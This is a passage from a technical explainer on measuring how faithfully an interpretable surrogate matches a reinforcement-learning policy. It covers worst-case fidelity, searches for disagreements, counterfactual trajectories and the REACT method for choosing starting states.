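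When nobody knows exactly what the new conditions will be, a team can borrow from Friedman and colleagues' tests by leaving one kind of condition out when fitting the surrogate, such as all recordings with a heavy pole, and then measuring fidelity on the omitted condition. If fidelity falls from 98% to 70%, the surrogate probably extrapolates badly to other changes too. A small fall is less informative, since one-hot attention passed one such test and failed another.

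#### Worst-case fidelity

A proof needs a limit on the largest disagreement, which an average can't provide. Worst-case fidelity over a chosen set of states S is

F_worst = 1 − max ℓ(π̂(s), π(s)), with the maximum over s in S.

With action mismatch as the loss, worst-case fidelity is 1 if the models agree everywhere in S and 0 if they disagree even once. It is more informative for continuous actions. For example, if pushes range from −3 to 3 and the loss is the gap between the two models' pushes divided by 6, a largest gap of 0.3 gives a worst-case fidelity of 0.95. An engineer would also need that 0.3 gap for the tolerant proof described above.

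The largest disagreement in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. If one state in 10,000 has a serious disagreement, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all such states about 90% of the time. For an ordinary tree and a small network, a verification tool can sometimes find the true maximum. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region in which the tree's action is constant, so the tool only has to find how far the network's action differs from that constant within the box. Checking single decisions this way should be easier than verifying the network over whole episodes, but it may still be too slow for large networks.

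Worst-case fidelity depends heavily on S. If S includes states that can't occur, one of them may determine the score. The score also doesn't measure how often the worst disagreement happens.

#### Searching for disagreements

A team can also search for disagreements, for example by starting from a recorded state and repeatedly changing it in whichever direction makes the two models differ more. This can find cases that random sampling would miss. Similarly, Ciftci and colleagues' adversary caused failures that random noise of the same size did not.

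One serious disagreement refutes the claim that the surrogate always matches the policy. But the cases found in a search can't show how common disagreements are, because the search targets them. A search that finds none is only weak evidence that none exist, since a longer search or a different starting point might have found one. If the team adds the cases it finds to the surrogate's training data, it needs to search again, because the refitted surrogate may disagree with the policy somewhere else.

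### Starting the policy from unusual states

Many of the states that a search finds could never occur, which is the main practical difficulty with searching. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by driving the agent to unusual states. They run the policy, pause it at a random moment, and let a second policy, designed to explore, take over for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then resumes, and people watch what it does. Every state they see is reachable, at least in the training environment.

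In one user study, an agent had learned to cross a small grid of four rooms, starting from the top-left room. Participants watched 10 examples of its behaviour and then answered questions about what it would do elsewhere in the grid.

| Examples shown | Chose the agent's real behaviour from three videos | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
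| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Only the first column shows a statistically significant advantage for the counterfactual examples. Guessing would have scored 33% there, so the participants who saw those examples did little better than chance. The other two groups did far worse, most likely because the ordinary examples showed the agent succeeding and people assumed it would succeed everywhere. With only 10 people in each group, the study is better evidence that familiar behaviour can mislead than that counterfactual examples produce understanding.

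Frost and colleagues tested videos, but the same procedure would work for a surrogate. Once the exploring policy returns control to the agent's policy, we can compare the surrogate's actions with that policy's at every step. This would still miss states that can't be reached in the training environment, and the researchers don't expect their method to help when the physics changes everywhere. They also wrote their exploring policy by hand to visit all reachable positions equally, which is easy in a small grid but much harder for a robot. Equal coverage is also only a guess about which states the agent will meet in use.

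*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) searches for informative starting states instead. Its method, REACT, keeps a set of 10 starting positions and improves it over 40 rounds by altering and recombining them. It favours positions whose episodes differ from those of the other positions in the set, judged by where the agent goes, how many different states it visits and how certain it is of its actions.

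The "surrogate" in the study's title is the score that guides the search, not a model that imitates the policy. The study uses "fidelity" to mean how widely returns vary across the chosen episodes, so ten episodes with the same return would score zero even if the agent behaved differently in each. On a simple grid, REACT scored about 0.75, compared with 0.35 for random starting positions. For a robot arm early in training, it scored about 0.8, compared with 0.1. Once the arm was fully trained, REACT scored no better than random positions, although its episodes covered visibly more of the workspace.

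To test a surrogate, a team could keep REACT's search but have it favour starting positions that lead to the most disagreement between the surrogate and the policy. The policy would still control the agent, so every later state would be one the policy reaches from that position. But the published experiments vary only the agent's starting position. A similar search could find a corner of the old warehouse where the explanation fails, but it would not show whether the explanation also fails on a ramp.
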